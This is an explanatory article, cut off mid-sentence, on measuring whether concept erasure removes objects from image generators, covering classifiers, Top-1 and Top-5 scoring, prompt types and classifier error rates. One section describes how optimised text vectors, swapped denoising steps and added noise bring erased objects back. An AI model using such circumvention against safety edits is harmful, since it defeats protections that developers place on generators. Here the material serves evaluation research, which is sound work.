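# Measuring whether an object has been removed from generated images: classifiers, Top-1 and Top-5 scoring, and overlapping category names

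## What is being measured, and the usual test

Concept erasure means editing a trained image generator so that it stops producing a chosen object, artistic style or person. Researchers developed it mainly with copyrighted styles and sexual images in mind, but much of the evidence on how well it works comes from ordinary objects such as churches and cassette players, because image classifiers that recognise these objects already exist. A computer can therefore go through thousands of generated pictures and count how many still show the object. This count is the standard measure of object removal, but it is sensitive to the wording of the prompts, the choice of classifier, the names of the categories and the rule for what counts as a hit.

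### Image generators and how to edit them

A text-to-image model generates a picture from a written description, called the prompt. Most of the experiments use Stable Diffusion, an openly released model, usually in version 1.4. Kim and Qi (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, divide the model into three parts. A text encoder turns the prompt into vectors of numbers. A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes a little of it at each of many steps, guided by the prompt's vectors, which it receives through layers called cross-attention. It works on a compressed version of the image, which an autoencoder then expands to full size. Because the starting noise is random, the same prompt gives a different picture each time, so a single picture without a church is weak evidence that the model can no longer generate churches.

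*Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues, 2023) reviews the alternatives to editing a trained model. The first release of Stable Diffusion came with a filter against explicit images, which anyone with the code could switch off. For version 2.0, the developers instead filtered the training data and trained again, which took 150,000 GPU-hours. On 4,703 test prompts, the new model still produced 417 images with exposed body parts, compared with 796 for version 1.4. Erasure changes the weights of a finished model (the numbers it acquired in training), so it takes far less computation than training again and leaves no separate filter to disable.

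Six erasure methods come up repeatedly in tests of object removal. ESD (Erased Stable Diffusion), which Gandikota and colleagues introduced in that paper, briefly retrains the model so that the target's name steers the image away from what it used to produce. UCE, from *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues, 2023), uses a formula instead of retraining to compute new cross-attention weights, which give the target's name the effect of some other phrase. *MACE* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) combines a formula edit with a small trained add-on module for each concept, and can remove up to 100 concepts together.

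*ConceptPrune* (Chavhan, Li and Hospedales, 2024) uses a cruder method, which finds the weights that matter most to the target, about 0.12% of the total, and sets them to zero. Adaptive Guided Erasure (AGE), from *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (Bui, Vu and colleagues, 2025), retrains the model to draw a closely related concept in place of the target, such as a Clumber spaniel for an English springer, and chooses that concept by an automatic search. Double Projections, the most recent of the six, comes from *Closed-Form Concept Erasure via Double Projections* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026). It uses a formula to edit the model, with the constraint that the model's response to a list of other concepts must not change.

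None of the six methods checks during the edit whether the object still appears in finished images. ESD and AGE reduce an error in the noise that the model predicts, and UCE solves a least-squares problem about text vectors. An edit can do well on its own objective while the model still generates the object. Gandikota and colleagues found that ESD sometimes removed only distinctive details, such as the crosses on churches or the ribs of parachutes, while the church or parachute remained.

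An edit can also spill over onto things that nobody meant to remove. Zhang and colleagues prove a version of this for UCE with a single target. Let $c$ be the text vector of the target, $p$ the vector of a concept to keep, and $\Delta W$ the change in the weights. If $p$ overlaps with $c$ by at least a fraction $\lambda$ (after a rescaling that takes in all the concepts in the edit), then

$$\|\Delta W p\| \ge \lambda\,\|\Delta W c\|.$$

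When the overlap is one half, the edit disturbs the concept we want to keep at least half as much as it disturbs the target, even though the formula includes a term to protect that concept.

So there are two things to establish, and Zhang and colleagues write both down. For every prompt $c$ that asks for the target, the probability of an unwanted picture should be no more than some small tolerance $\delta$:

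$$\Pr_{x \sim p_\theta(\cdot \mid c)}\left[x \in \mathcal{X}_{\text{target}}\right] \le \delta.$$

For every other prompt, the pictures should stay close to those of the original model. We can estimate these probabilities by generating many pictures, but we can't read them directly from the weights.

### The test, step by step

Suppose the target class, the object to remove, is "church". The tester edits a copy of the model and keeps the unedited model for comparison. The edited model then generates several hundred images from a prompt that names the object, such as "an image of a church", using different starting noise for each. A classifier labels each image, and the tester counts how many are labeled "church". The tester repeats this with prompts that name the retained classes, which are the objects the edited model should still draw and the classifier should still recognize. Running the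 same prompts through the unedited model gives the baseline accuracy, which is nearly always below 100% because the model sometimes draws the wrong thing and the classifier sometimes mislabels a correct image.

The classifier nearly always comes out of ImageNet, a large database of photographs that people sorted into categories. The usual version has 1,000 of them, many very specific: more than a hundred are breeds of dog. ResNet-50, a network with 50 layers, is the common choice for this test (other classifiers can give other answers). For each picture it computes one raw number $z_j$ for each of the 1,000 labels, and a function known as softmax converts these into scores:

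$$p_j = \frac{e^{z_j}}{\sum_{i=1}^{1000} e^{z_i}}.$$

The scores are all positive and sum to one. With only three labels, whose raw numbers are 5, 3 and 1, the scores would be 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016.

Because the 1,000 scores always sum to one, a label's score can rise only if others fall. A picture of a church with a school bus parked in front may split its score between the two labels, although both objects are clearly visible. There is also no label for "none of these", so one of the labels will rank first even for a plain grey rectangle.

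Most removal tests take their objects from Imagenette, a set of ten ImageNet classes that the machine-learning group fast.ai chose because they are easy to tell apart: church, golf ball, tench (a freshwater fish), garbage truck, parachute, English springer (a breed of dog), gas pump, chain saw, French horn and cassette player. The classifier still chooses among all 1,000 ImageNet labels, not just these ten.

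Most other concepts have no comparable classifier. Bui, Vuong and colleagues (2024), in *Erasing Undesirable Concepts in Diffusion Models with Adversarial Preservation*, point out that no classifier could cover everything a generator can draw, and they count the lack of a proper metric among the field's main obstacles. To judge the removal of artists' styles, Gandikota and colleagues had to ask 13 people to rate, on a five-point scale, how likely it was that a picture came from a given artist. Object removal became the standard quantitative test largely because ImageNet had already defined the categories.

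### From labels to percentages

Let $x_1, \dots, x_N$ be $N$ pictures that a model generated from prompts naming class $c$, and let $T_k(x_i)$ be the set of the $k$ labels with the highest scores for picture $x_i$. The Top-k accuracy for that class is

$$A_k(c) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\left[c \in T_k(x_i)\right],$$

where the bracket equals 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 if it is false. In words: count the pictures for which the right label is among the first $k$ guesses, and divide by the number of pictures. Top-1 accuracy looks only at the classifier's first guess. Top-5 accuracy looks at the first five, so it can never be lower than Top-1 on the same pictures and may be a good deal higher.

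Top-$k$ accuracy depends only on how the classifier ranks the labels. A picture that scores 0.30 for "church" is a Top-1 hit if no other label scores higher, and it counts as much as a picture that scores 0.99. Most papers report only this accuracy. In the AGE paper, Bui and colleagues call it the "Detection Score" and also report a "Confident Score", which averages the classifier's scores for the class, using zero whenever the class falls outside the top $k$.

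Erased accuracy and retained accuracy are both measured on pictures from the edited model. Erased accuracy is $A_k$ for the target class, and a lower value means stronger removal. Retained accuracy is the average of $A_k$ over the retained classes, with each class under its own name, and a higher value is better. Zhang and colleagues report retained accuracy as a "preservation drop", its fall from the baseline.

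Another pair of names is also in use. In their 2024 paper, Bui and colleagues give an erasing success rate, ESR-k, which is the percentage of pictures prompted with a target's name in which the target is absent from the top $k$ guesses, and a preserving success rate, PSR-k, which is the percentage of pictures of retained classes in which the right object is present there. PSR-k is simply retained accuracy. ESR-k is erased accuracy turned upside down, because for any picture the target's label either is among the top $k$ or is not:

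$$\text{ESR-}k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(1 - \mathbf{1}\left[c \in T_k(x_i)\right]\right) = 1 - A_k(c),$$

or 100% minus the Top-k erased accuracy. An erased accuracy of 5% and an ESR of 95% are the same result.

Bui and colleagues removed five Imagenette classes at a time and kept the other five, in four different combinations. They scored the original, unedited Stable Diffusion in the same way, and it had an ESR-1 of 22.0%, a PSR-1 of 78.0%, an ESR-5 of 2.4% and a PSR-5 of 97.6%. Each ESR and its matching PSR add up to 100%, as one would expect if every class was a target as often as it was retained. Because even the unedited model has an "erasing success rate" of 22% on the first guess, an edited model's ESR means little without the unedited model's score for comparison.

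Kim and Qi also define an "Erasure Success Rate" (ESR), but their formula counts the images in which the classifier still finds the erased concept. That is Top-1 erased accuracy, so lower values are better. Anyone who compares ESR figures from different papers has to check whether higher or lower is better in each.

### The original experiment

This form of the test comes from the 2023 paper in which Gandikota and colleagues introduced ESD. They made ten edited models, each with one Imagenette class removed, using ESD-u, a variant that leaves cross-attention unchanged and retrains the other layers, which contribute to an object's appearance whether or not the prompt mentions it. With the prompt "an image of a [class name]", they generated 500 images of each of the ten classes from the unedited model and each edited model, 55,000 images in total. A ResNet-50 classified the images, and only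 its top prediction counted.

On the target class, average accuracy fell from 78.2% to 12.6%. Per 500 pictures, that is a drop from 391 recognisable objects to 63. In the other notation ESR-1 rose from 21.8% to 87.4%. On the nine classes that each model was supposed to keep, average accuracy fell from 78.2% to 63.2%, or from 391 pictures in 500 to 316. (The two baselines agree for an arithmetical reason: over the ten models, every class is the target once and a retained class nine times, so both averages give each class the same weight.)

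The edits greatly reduced accuracy on the erased class, but they also had a large side effect, lowering accuracy on the other nine classes by an average of 15 percentage points. These averages cover very different cases. French horn had the lowest erased accuracy of the ten, 0.4%, and the model without French horns also had the lowest retained accuracy, 49.4%. Gandikota and colleagues mention visible distortions in that model's pictures of other things. Church had the highest accuracy on both measures. The classifier still found a church in 54.2% of the pictures after the edit, and the model's accuracy on the other classes was 71.6%. The remaining eight classes follow this pattern less closely.

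A second experiment in the same paper varies the strength of the edit. The target was nudity, and the Imagenette objects served only to measure side effects, with 1,000 images per class. ESD has a setting, $\eta$, for how hard the retraining pushes away from the target. At $\eta = 1$, the edit removed 83% of nudity cases and reduced classification accuracy on the objects by 7%. At $\eta = 3$ the figures were 88% and 14%, and at $\eta = 10$ they were 92% and 34%. Raising $\eta$ from 1 to 10 thus removed nine more percentage points of nudity cases, but made the loss of accuracy on the objects almost five times as large. If a paper reported only erased accuracy, the strongest setting would look best.

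Later groups have mostly kept the ten classes and the ResNet-50 but changed other parts of the procedure. Bui and colleagues erase five classes at once and check the classifier's top five guesses as well as its first. Zhang and colleagues return to erasing one class at a time and checking only the first guess, but they treat "cassette player" and "tape player" as the same class.

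## Choosing the objects and the prompts

The ten Imagenette classes are easy for a classifier to tell apart, but they weren't chosen for being hard to erase. If every method removes an object almost completely, a test on that object can't rank the methods, and a better classifier or scoring rule won't change that.

### Easy and hard objects

In *Erasing with Precision*, Fuchi and Takagi (2025) tested 11 erasure methods on 18 concepts, using a protocol they call EraseEval. Six concepts were objects, and the others were artistic styles, celebrities, and copyrighted characters or logos. They drew three objects at random from Imagenette (tench, gas pump and golf ball) and three from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten broad categories (cat, dog and frog).

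EraseEval does without an ImageNet classifier. The unedited and the edited model each draw a picture from a prompt that names the target, and GPT-4o, a language model that accepts images, writes a caption for each picture. A text encoder turns the two captions into vectors $t$ and $t'$. The first measure is

$$M_1 = \lambda \cos(t, t').$$

The cosine is close to 1 if the two captions describe similar scenes. The factor $\lambda$ is 0 if the caption of the edited model's picture mentions the target and a separate detection model also detects it there, and 1 otherwise. A high $M_1$ therefore means the target is gone and the rest of the scene is mostly unchanged.

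The second measure uses prompts that suggest the target without naming it, and compares the vectors $v$ and $v'$ of the pictures themselves:

$$M_2 = \lambda \cos(v, v').$$

The last two measure side effects, on prompts for everyday scenes. Let $S$ and $S'$ be the average CLIP score (how well the pictures match their prompts) before and after the edit, and $D$ and $D'$ the distance between the model's pictures and a reference set. After some rearranging,

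$$M_3 = \min\left(\frac{S'}{S},\, 1\right), \qquad M_4 = \max\left(0,\, \min\left(2 - \frac{D'}{D},\, 1\right)\right).$$

$M_4$ reaches zero once the edit has doubled the distance. The combined score is the fourth root of the product of all four, so it is zero if any of them is zero.

All 11 methods scored between 0.936 and 0.972 on the first measure, $M_1$, for each of the three Imagenette objects. On the three animals, the scores range from 0 to 0.973. Since a picture without the target scores about 0.97 and a picture with it scores 0, $M_1$ is roughly the share of pictures without the target. ESD had the highest score on gas pumps but scored exactly zero on cats, dogs and frogs. MACE removed the cat from about one picture in five and the dog from about one in ten. UCE removed cats and frogs but left the dog in about four pictures out of five.

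Only Receler and SDD (safe self-distillation) succeeded on all three animals. Receler attaches a small trained module to the model. SDD damaged everything else so badly that its $M_4$ was zero. For the remaining methods, $M_3$ and $M_4$ were mostly close to 1 and did little to distinguish one method from another.

Fuchi and Takagi generated only five images per prompt, so the smaller differences may well be due to chance, but the large ones are not. If ESD removed cats from 90% of pictures, the chance of it failing on all five would be one in 100,000.

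One plausible reason a dog is harder to erase than a tench is that "dog" is a broader category. A tench is a single species, so a model passes if it draws some other fish, while a model with dogs erased has to avoid every breed.

The combined score hides part of this contrast. Fuchi and Takagi average each measure over the six objects before multiplying, which gives ESD a combined score of 0.617 for objects. If they had multiplied the measures for each object first, ESD would have scored zero on half of the objects.

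### One object or five

A tester can also keep the Imagenette classes and make the task harder by erasing several together. In *Unlearn in Context*, Pham, Truong and colleagues (2026) compared removing one class with removing five (cassette player, church, garbage truck, parachute and French horn). They tested UCE, ESD, AGE, AP (adversarial preservation, from the 2024 paper by Bui and colleagues) and ACE (anti-editing concept erasure), each with and without their own add-on. For most of the methods, the add-on means training on the target's name in varied scenes instead of on the name alone.

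They report both ESR-1 and ESR-5, but use ESR-5 for the detailed comparison. Cassette players show why. The unedited model already has an ESR-1 of 0.880 on them, because the classifier seldom ranks "cassette player" first, and that leaves almost nothing for an edit to improve. Its ESR-5 is 0.068. Without the add-on, the edited models had these ESR-5 scores, where 1 means complete removal:

| Method | Cassette player alone | Garbage truck alone | Five objects together |
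|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 0.992 | 0.980 | 0.887 |
| ESD | 0.990 | 0.934 | 0.754 |
| AP | 0.988 | 0.998 | 0.829 |
| AGE | 0.988 | 0.584 | 0.645 |
| ACE | 1.000 | 0.874 | 0.829 |

Erasing a single object can reveal large differences between methods, depending on the object. Pham and colleagues conclude that single-object erasure leaves little room for improvement, and that differences become clear only when five objects are erased at once. The cassette player results fit that conclusion, with all five methods within 0.012 of each other. For the garbage truck, however, the best and worst methods are 0.41 apart, a wider gap than in the five-object test (0.24). Testing AGE on cassette players alone would have revealed no problem with it.

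The five-object test makes side effects easier to see. ESD's PSR-5 on the retained classes was 0.874 with only the cassette player erased and 0.634 with five objects erased, against 0.961 for the unedited model. AGE preserved the most, at 0.935, but was the weakest of the five methods at erasing.

### From bare names to scenes

The original ESD experiment used a single sentence pattern, but Pham and colleagues wrote prompts at five levels. Level 0 is the bare name, as in "Image of Cassette Player". Level 1 puts the object in a setting, such as a stage floor during band practice. Levels 2, 3 and 4 ask for a close-up, a mid-range view and a long-range view, and tell the model to keep the object visible. The five-object test used 500 prompts from each level, for a total of 2,500.

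When prompts contained only the object's name, ESD had an ESR-5 of 0.934. When they placed the object in a setting (level 1), this dropped to 0.644, so the classifier found the object in 36% of the pictures instead of 7%. AP fell from 0.966 to 0.762 and AGE from 0.814 to 0.572, while UCE barely changed, from 0.864 to 0.860. ESD therefore ranks above UCE on bare names but far below it on level 1 prompts.

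Pham and colleagues' explanation starts with the text encoder, which processes the whole prompt at once. The vectors it produces for "cassette player" depend on the surrounding words, so the object corresponds to a region of vectors. To illustrate this, they added random noise to the text vectors of the unedited model. At a noise ratio of 0.3, the classifier's top five guesses still included the cassette player in 74% of images and the church in 91%. An edit that changes the model's response to the object's name alone may leave its response to much of the surrounding region unchanged.

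Scenes can also lower the score even when nothing has been erased, because they draw emphasis away from the object, as Pham and colleagues point out, and because the object is small in a long-range view. UCE's ESR-5 rose steadily from 0.860 at level 1 to 0.934 at level 4, and some of that rise may come from cassette players too small for the classifier to detect. We would need the unedited model's score at each level to know how much.

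Whether the add-on helps also depends on the mix of prompts. On bare names, ESD scored 0.692 with the add-on and 0.934 without it, but the add-on version did better at every other level and averaged higher, 0.821 to 0.754. Plain ESD was trained on prompts like those of level 0, and the add-on version on prompts like those of level 1. Each did better on the kind of prompt it was trained on, and four of the five levels describe a scene or a viewpoint. If bare names counted for half of the total and the other four levels shared the rest, plain ESD would win, 0.822 to 0.773, and plain AP would also beat AP with the add-on. Neither weighting is wrong, but readers should know which one produced the ranking.

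### Describing the object without naming it

A prompt can also leave out the object's name. EraseEval's $M_2$ uses such prompts, and Fuchi and Takagi kept only those from which the unedited model drew the target. One method, SPM (semi-permeable membrane), passed nearly every cat test when the prompt contained the word "cat" and failed every one when it didn't. On dogs, eight of the 11 methods scored zero. Every method had erased gas pumps when the prompt named them, but without the name, scores ranged from 0.29 to 0.68. These figures are harder to interpret than those for $M_1$, because the similarity between two pictures varies a lot even when the target is gone. An intermediate $M_2$ score can mean that the object sometimes came back or that the rest of the picture changed.

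A larger test reports the two things separately. Wei, Nakashima and Garcia (2025), in *EMMA*, erased 79 everyday objects, the categories of the COCO image collection without "person", and generated 30 images from each prompt. Their explicit prompts contain the object's name, either alone or fused with another word, as in "cutecat". Their implicit prompts consist of synonyms and of short and long descriptions written by ChatGPT. The long one for a dog begins "A loyal and energetic companion with a wagging tail". The table gives the percentage of pictures in which a classifier still found the object, so lower is better for the edited models (Wei and colleagues print the complement, the percentage in which it was absent):

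| Model | Name | Fused name | Short description | Long description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 94.3 | 76.1 | 70.7 | 76.8 |
| ESD | 10.3 | 9.0 | 32.4 | 38.3 |
| UCE | 17.4 | 13.2 | 22.0 | 26.2 |
| MACE | 1.4 | 2.2 | 23.6 | 29.5 |

Going by the name alone, MACE is the best of the three methods and UCE the worst. On both kinds of description UCE is the best and ESD the worst. (Wei and colleagues write that ESD and UCE do best on implicit prompts, but their own figures support this only for UCE.)

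The unedited model's row is essential because that model also draws the object less often from a description than from its name. Dividing each edited model's rate by the unedited model's gives a fairer comparison. When the prompt named the object, it appeared in MACE's pictures 1.5% as often as in the unedited model's. With a long description instead, the figure rose to 38%. For ESD it rose from 11% to 50%, and for UCE from 18% to 34%.

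Without the unedited model as a baseline, a method that does almost nothing can seem to remove objects even when the prompt describes them instead of naming them. Concept ablation, another method in the comparison, had a success rate of 16.5% on names and 25.7% on short descriptions, but the unedited model already failed to draw the object from 29.3% of the same descriptions. The problem is much worse with celebrities. The unedited model failed to draw the right person from 96.0% of short descriptions and 92.5% of long ones, so every method gets a high score whether it works or not.

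The descriptions themselves seem sound. Wei and colleagues gave 94 of them to four native English speakers and asked them to pick the concept each one described from five options. They chose correctly every time for objects and 93% of the time for celebrities. People can evidently identify a celebrity from a description that doesn't help the generator much.

EMMA and EraseEval report different results for ESD. In EMMA, ESD removed the object from about 90% of the pictures generated from plain names, across 79 categories that include cats and dogs. In EraseEval, it failed on every cat and dog. EMMA's figure is an average, so cats and dogs may be unusually hard to remove. But Fuchi and Takagi also reimplemented the methods for EraseEval, and different training settings could account for some of the gap.

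### Inputs found by optimisation

The prompts so far are ones a person might type, but a tester with access to the edited model's weights can instead have a computer search for the input that best brings the object back. *Circumventing Concept Erasure Methods For Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2023) showed that this works. Classification accuracy on erased objects dropped sharply with ordinary prompts, but for every method tested, average accuracy rose again after the search learned a new text vector from pictures of the object.

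*When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (Lu, Kriplani and colleagues, 2025) applied the same idea to seven methods and ten objects, nine of them from Imagenette, and scored the pictures by ResNet-50's first guess. On plain prompts, accuracy on the erased object was between 0% and 4.4%, so by that test all seven methods succeeded. With an optimised text vector, the range was 0.6% to 71.2%. UCE rose from 4.4% to 71.2%, and ESD-u from 1.0% to 31.8%. Gradient ascent, which trains the model directly against pictures of the target, was lowest at 0.6%, but its accuracy on unrelated concepts was 52.2%, compared with 75.0% for UCE.

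The 71.2% shows that UCE's edited models can still draw the objects, given the right input. It doesn't fully prove that the models retained knowledge of the objects, because the search learns from example pictures, so the new vector may carry some information about the object into the model. The same search achieved nothing on the gradient ascent model, which suggests that the vector can't supply everything, but that model had also lost much of its general ability to draw.

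Lu and colleagues also tried inputs that need no such search. In one test, the unedited model ran the first 10 of 50 denoising steps and the edited model ran the rest. The classifier then found the target in 62.1% of UCE's pictures, compared with 78.0% when the unedited model ran every step. For STEREO, a method that trains against adversarial prompts, accuracy was 21.2%, compared with 0.0% on plain prompts. The unedited model has already formed a rough picture when the edited one takes over, so it accounts for some of the accuracy in this test.

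In another test, UCE's accuracy rose to 21.9% with extra random noise added at every step. This figure isn't comparable with the 4.4%, because the test involved generating 24 pictures for each prompt and keeping the one that best matched the target. If each picture had an independent 4.4% chance of showing the object, at least one of the 24 would show it about 66% of the time.

### The fault in the inpainting test

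Inpainting means filling a hole in an existing picture. Lu and colleagues used the unedited model to generate pictures of the target, blanked out a square in the middle of each, and had each edited model fill it in. The reasoning is that a model with no knowledge of churches shouldn't be able to complete a church. The classifier found the target in 61.7% to 69.1% of the completed pictures, depending on the method, and in 77.7% of those the unedited model completed, so all seven methods appear to have failed badly.

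But the classifier received the whole picture. The pictures measured 512 by 512 pixels and the square 225 by 225, so the hole took up

$$\frac{225^2}{512^2} \approx 19\%$$

of the area. The other 81% was the original image of the target, which no edited model had touched. A church with a hole in its façade still has a steeple and a churchyard, and the classifier may well label it "church" whatever fills the hole.

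Lu and colleagues observe that gradient ascent and STEREO painted little or nothing meaningful into the hole, yet these two methods scored 61.7% and 63.8%. Most of the accuracy in this test therefore probably comes from the surroundings, and the edited models differ by only about seven percentage points. A simple control would be to fill the hole with plain grey and classify the pictures again. Only accuracy above the grey-filled score could count as evidence of what the edited model drew.

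Lu and colleagues avoided the problem in their other measure, the CLIP similarity between the picture and the name of the target, by computing it only inside the masked square, so it reflects what the models painted. The unedited model scored 29.5, UCE 26.9 and STEREO 22.7. The models rank in much the same order on both measures.

### What a low score on a plain prompt establishes

Erased accuracy on a plain prompt estimates the chance that the edited model draws the object when someone types its name in that form. This is the right measure if the concern is an ordinary user who types "a church" and gets a church, and a score near zero is then a good result. But the requirement that Zhang and colleagues stated covers every prompt that asks for the target, and a test with one sentence pattern checks only one of those prompts.

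The score on plain prompts also can't replace the scores on other inputs. In EMMA, MACE did much better than UCE on names but slightly worse on descriptions, so even the ranking of methods can differ between types of prompt. Nor does the plain score show whether the model has lost the object or is only being steered away from it. Lu and colleagues conclude, from more than 100,000 generated images, that most existing methods steer the model away from a concept without removing what it has learned. Their evidence comes from the other inputs, since all seven methods looked nearly perfect on plain prompts.

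If the classifier is right, a high score on a plain prompt means the model still draws the object when someone types its name, so the edit has failed whatever happens on other prompts.

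## Choosing the classifier

A classifier's sensitivity is the share of pictures containing an object in which it reports that object. Its false-positive rate is the share of pictures without the object in which it reports the object. Low sensitivity makes an edit look more thorough than it is, because every object the classifier misses is counted as removed, while a high false-positive rate makes the edit look less thorough. Both rates depend on the kind of classifier and on the pictures, so a classifier that does well on the unedited model's pictures may do much worse on an edited model's.

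### One picture, three verdicts

Take the church with a school bus parked in front of it, and suppose that a ResNet-50 gives "school bus" a raw number of 6 and "church" a raw number of 5, while the other 998 labels together add 50 to the sum in the softmax formula. The scores are then

$$p_{\text{bus}} = \frac{e^6}{e^6 + e^5 + 50} \approx 0.67, \qquad p_{\text{church}} = \frac{e^5}{e^6 + e^5 + 50} \approx 0.25.$$

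Suppose an image shows a church and a bus, and the classifier's first guess is "bus". If only the first guess counts, the tester records that the church is gone, even though it is still in the image. If the bus were absent and the classifier's raw outputs for the other categories stayed the same, the score for "church" would rise to about 0.75, although the church itself had not changed.

A multi-label detector scores every label separately, and the scores don't have to sum to one:

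$$p_j = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z_j}}.$$

With raw numbers of 2 for the bus and 1 for the church, the scores are 0.88 and 0.73. Both are above the usual cut-off of 0.5, so the detector reports both objects.

The third option is a vision-language model, a language model that accepts images. The tester gives the model the picture and asks whether the picture shows a church. The right answer is yes, and the bus matters only if it hides too much of the building.

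For this picture, the detector and the yes-or-no question both fit the purpose better than the ResNet-50, which classifies a picture by its main object. The difference matters most if an edit changes the composition. A model that still draws churches, but smaller and behind other things, would get a low erased accuracy from the ResNet-50. Pictures with several objects are also common. Wei and colleagues left "person" out of EMMA's list of objects partly because generated pictures of things like backpacks often include people.

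Multi-label detectors are limited to a fixed set of categories. EMMA uses ML-Decoder, which covers the 80 COCO categories. These include "bus" but not "church", so anyone who wants to check for churches with a multi-label detector has to find or train another one. A vision-language model can be asked about any object that has a name, but its answers may be wrong.

### How often the ImageNet classifier is right

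*Rethinking Machine Unlearning in Image Generation Models* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) measured the error rates of a ResNet-50 on two of the usual targets, churches and parachutes. The test sets were ImageNet photographs, web images from Stable Diffusion's training data, and pictures generated by the unedited model. Each set had equal numbers of pictures with and without the object. The table gives the sensitivity in per cent.

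| Object | ImageNet photographs | Web images | Generated pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parachute | 98.0 | 83.5 | 70.2 |
| Church | 74.0 | 56.2 | 75.8 |

False positives were almost absent. The reported precision (the share of positive verdicts that are correct) works out at a single false alarm in 4,150 pictures without the object. So if the ResNet-50 reports a parachute, there almost certainly is one, but if it reports none, that is much weaker evidence. At a sensitivity of 70%, a model that draws parachutes in 10% of its pictures would get an erased accuracy of about 7%. (A later section deals with correcting for this.)

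The false-positive rate may be higher in a real erasure test. The classifier can assign hundreds of other labels to a picture without a church, so it is unlikely to label a random street scene "church". But an edited model that has lost only the cross and the steeple produces buildings that are nearly churches, and Liu and colleagues' figures don't cover such images.

Liu and colleagues attribute the misses to a shift between the photographs used to train the classifier and the generated pictures it has to classify. That explanation fits the parachutes, where sensitivity falls from 98% on photographs to 70% on generated pictures, but not the churches. The classifier missed about a quarter of the churches in ImageNet's own photographs and did no worse on generated ones. The photograph tests are small, with 50 parachutes and 100 churches. For the churches, a more likely cause is that similar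 categories compete with "church", which the next section discusses.

Some of the errors may also come from the labels, which were taken from the prompts. If the image generator left out the parachute, the picture was still labeled "parachute", and the classifier was marked wrong for not finding one. This probably explains only a small part of the 30%. Liu and colleagues also used CLIP, a model that measures how well a phrase fits a picture, to choose between "parachute" and "bird" for the same pictures, and it chose "parachute" for 99.0% of them. Choosing between those two is easy, but such a high figure would be unlikely if nearly a third of the pictures had no parachute.

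They trained their own classifier, leaving CLIP's image model unchanged and adding a small output layer for each target, trained on photographs, web images and generated pictures. On generated pictures, its sensitivity was 99.4% for churches and about 96.7% for parachutes. However, false alarms rose to about 12 in 1,000 pictures for each object, so a perfect edit would still score about 1.2%. This matters because many methods have erased accuracies of only a few per cent on plain prompts. The ResNet-50 is better for telling 0% from 1%, but the trained classifier is much better for telling 20% from 30%. The trained classifier also needs thousands of new pictures for every new object.

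Detectors for other targets did worse, which makes the ImageNet classifier one of the field's more reliable tools by comparison. NudeNet, which many papers use to count exposed body parts, found nudity in only 57% of the generated pictures that should have contained it. The rate for Q16, a classifier for harmful images, was 6%.

### CLIP with a list or a threshold

CLIP turns a picture into a vector $v$ and a phrase into a vector $t_c$, and the cosine between them measures how well they match. The simplest way to get a verdict is to write down a short list of names and take the best match:

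$$\hat{c} = \arg\max_{c} \cos(v, t_c).$$

The object tests in the MACE paper work this way, with the ten CIFAR-10 categories as the list (airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck). Like the ResNet-50, the classifier always picks one of the names on its list, but this list has only ten.

A short list of labels can therefore produce misleading results. Wei and colleagues note that MACE's standard set-up redirects an erased object to "sky". If the target was "cat", a picture of empty sky will probably match "airplane" or "bird" best, and the test correctly records that the cat is gone. If the target was "airplane", the classifier may well label the same empty sky "airplane", and the test records a successful edit as a failure. A method that replaces cats with lynxes has a similar problem, because "lynx" isn't on the list and "cat" is the closest name. With ImageNet's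 1,000 labels, the classifier could choose "lynx" instead.

The alternative is to count an object as present whenever the cosine exceeds a threshold, which allows any number of objects to be present, or none. The threshold is hard to choose because CLIP's cosines fall within a narrow range. In an example from Wei and colleagues, a picture of a woman with several bags scores 0.280 for "person", 0.274 for "handbag" and 0.127 for "chair". Their threshold was 0.265, so the handbag passed by 0.009.

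In *TILDE*, George, Murata and colleagues (2026) give an idea of how many false positives a lower threshold produces. Their erasure method penalizes the model during training for pictures whose CLIP score for the target is too high. For objects, the penalty starts at 0.21, and they recommend setting this point so that only 5% to 10% of harmless pictures score above it. A classifier with the same threshold would have a false-positive rate of 5% to 10% on those pictures. Raising the threshold reduces false positives but misses more objects. For nudity and Van Gogh's style, Liu and colleagues found that the CLIP scores of pictures with and without the target overlap so much that no threshold would separate them well.

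TILDE also illustrates the risk of judging removal with the model used in training. Its training pushes the CLIP match with the target below 0.21, so a CLIP classifier with a threshold of 0.265 (assuming the same version of CLIP) would count the target as removed from nearly every image that a successfully trained model draws, even if a person could still see it. George and colleagues avoid this in their main accuracy figures by using a different model as the judge. The CLIP scores they report alongside come from the version of CLIP used in training. They present this as an advantage because it puts the scores on the same scale as the training threshold, but it also means the scores aren't an independent check.

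A diffusion model can do the same job as CLIP. The tester adds noise $\epsilon$ to the picture and has the model predict that noise several times, once with each name as the prompt. The name that gives the smallest average error wins:

$$\hat{c} = \arg\min_{c}\; \mathbb{E}_{t,\epsilon}\left\|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t, c)\right\|^2.$$

Here $x_t$ is the picture with the noise of step $t$ added, and $\epsilon_\theta$ is the model's prediction. The list can include an empty prompt. If the empty prompt has the smallest error, none of the names helped the model predict the picture, and the verdict is "none of these", which an ordinary ImageNet classifier can't give. The method is slow because every name needs many predictions before the averages settle. The tester also has to use an unedited model, since the edit deliberately changes the predictions for the target's name.

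### EMMA's comparison on edited models

Liu and colleagues tested classifiers only on the unedited model's pictures. Wei and colleagues checked three candidate classifiers for EMMA against human labels on pictures from edited models.

The candidates were ML-Decoder, CLIP with a threshold of 0.265, and ShareGPT4V, a vision-language model that writes long captions. Wei and colleagues searched ShareGPT4V's captions for the names of COCO objects instead of asking it yes-or-no questions. The pictures came from models edited with MACE, UCE or ESD to remove one of four objects: bicycle, backpack, cat or fire hydrant. Some prompts named the object and others only described it. For each object and method, Wei and colleagues picked 50 pictures at random and listed the COCO objects in them by hand, for a total of 600 labelled pictures. For comparison, they generated 50 pictures per object from the unedited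 model, using only prompts that named the object.

They measured agreement with the Jaccard index. If $L_P$ is the set of objects that the classifier reports and $L_{GT}$ the set that the human labels contain, then

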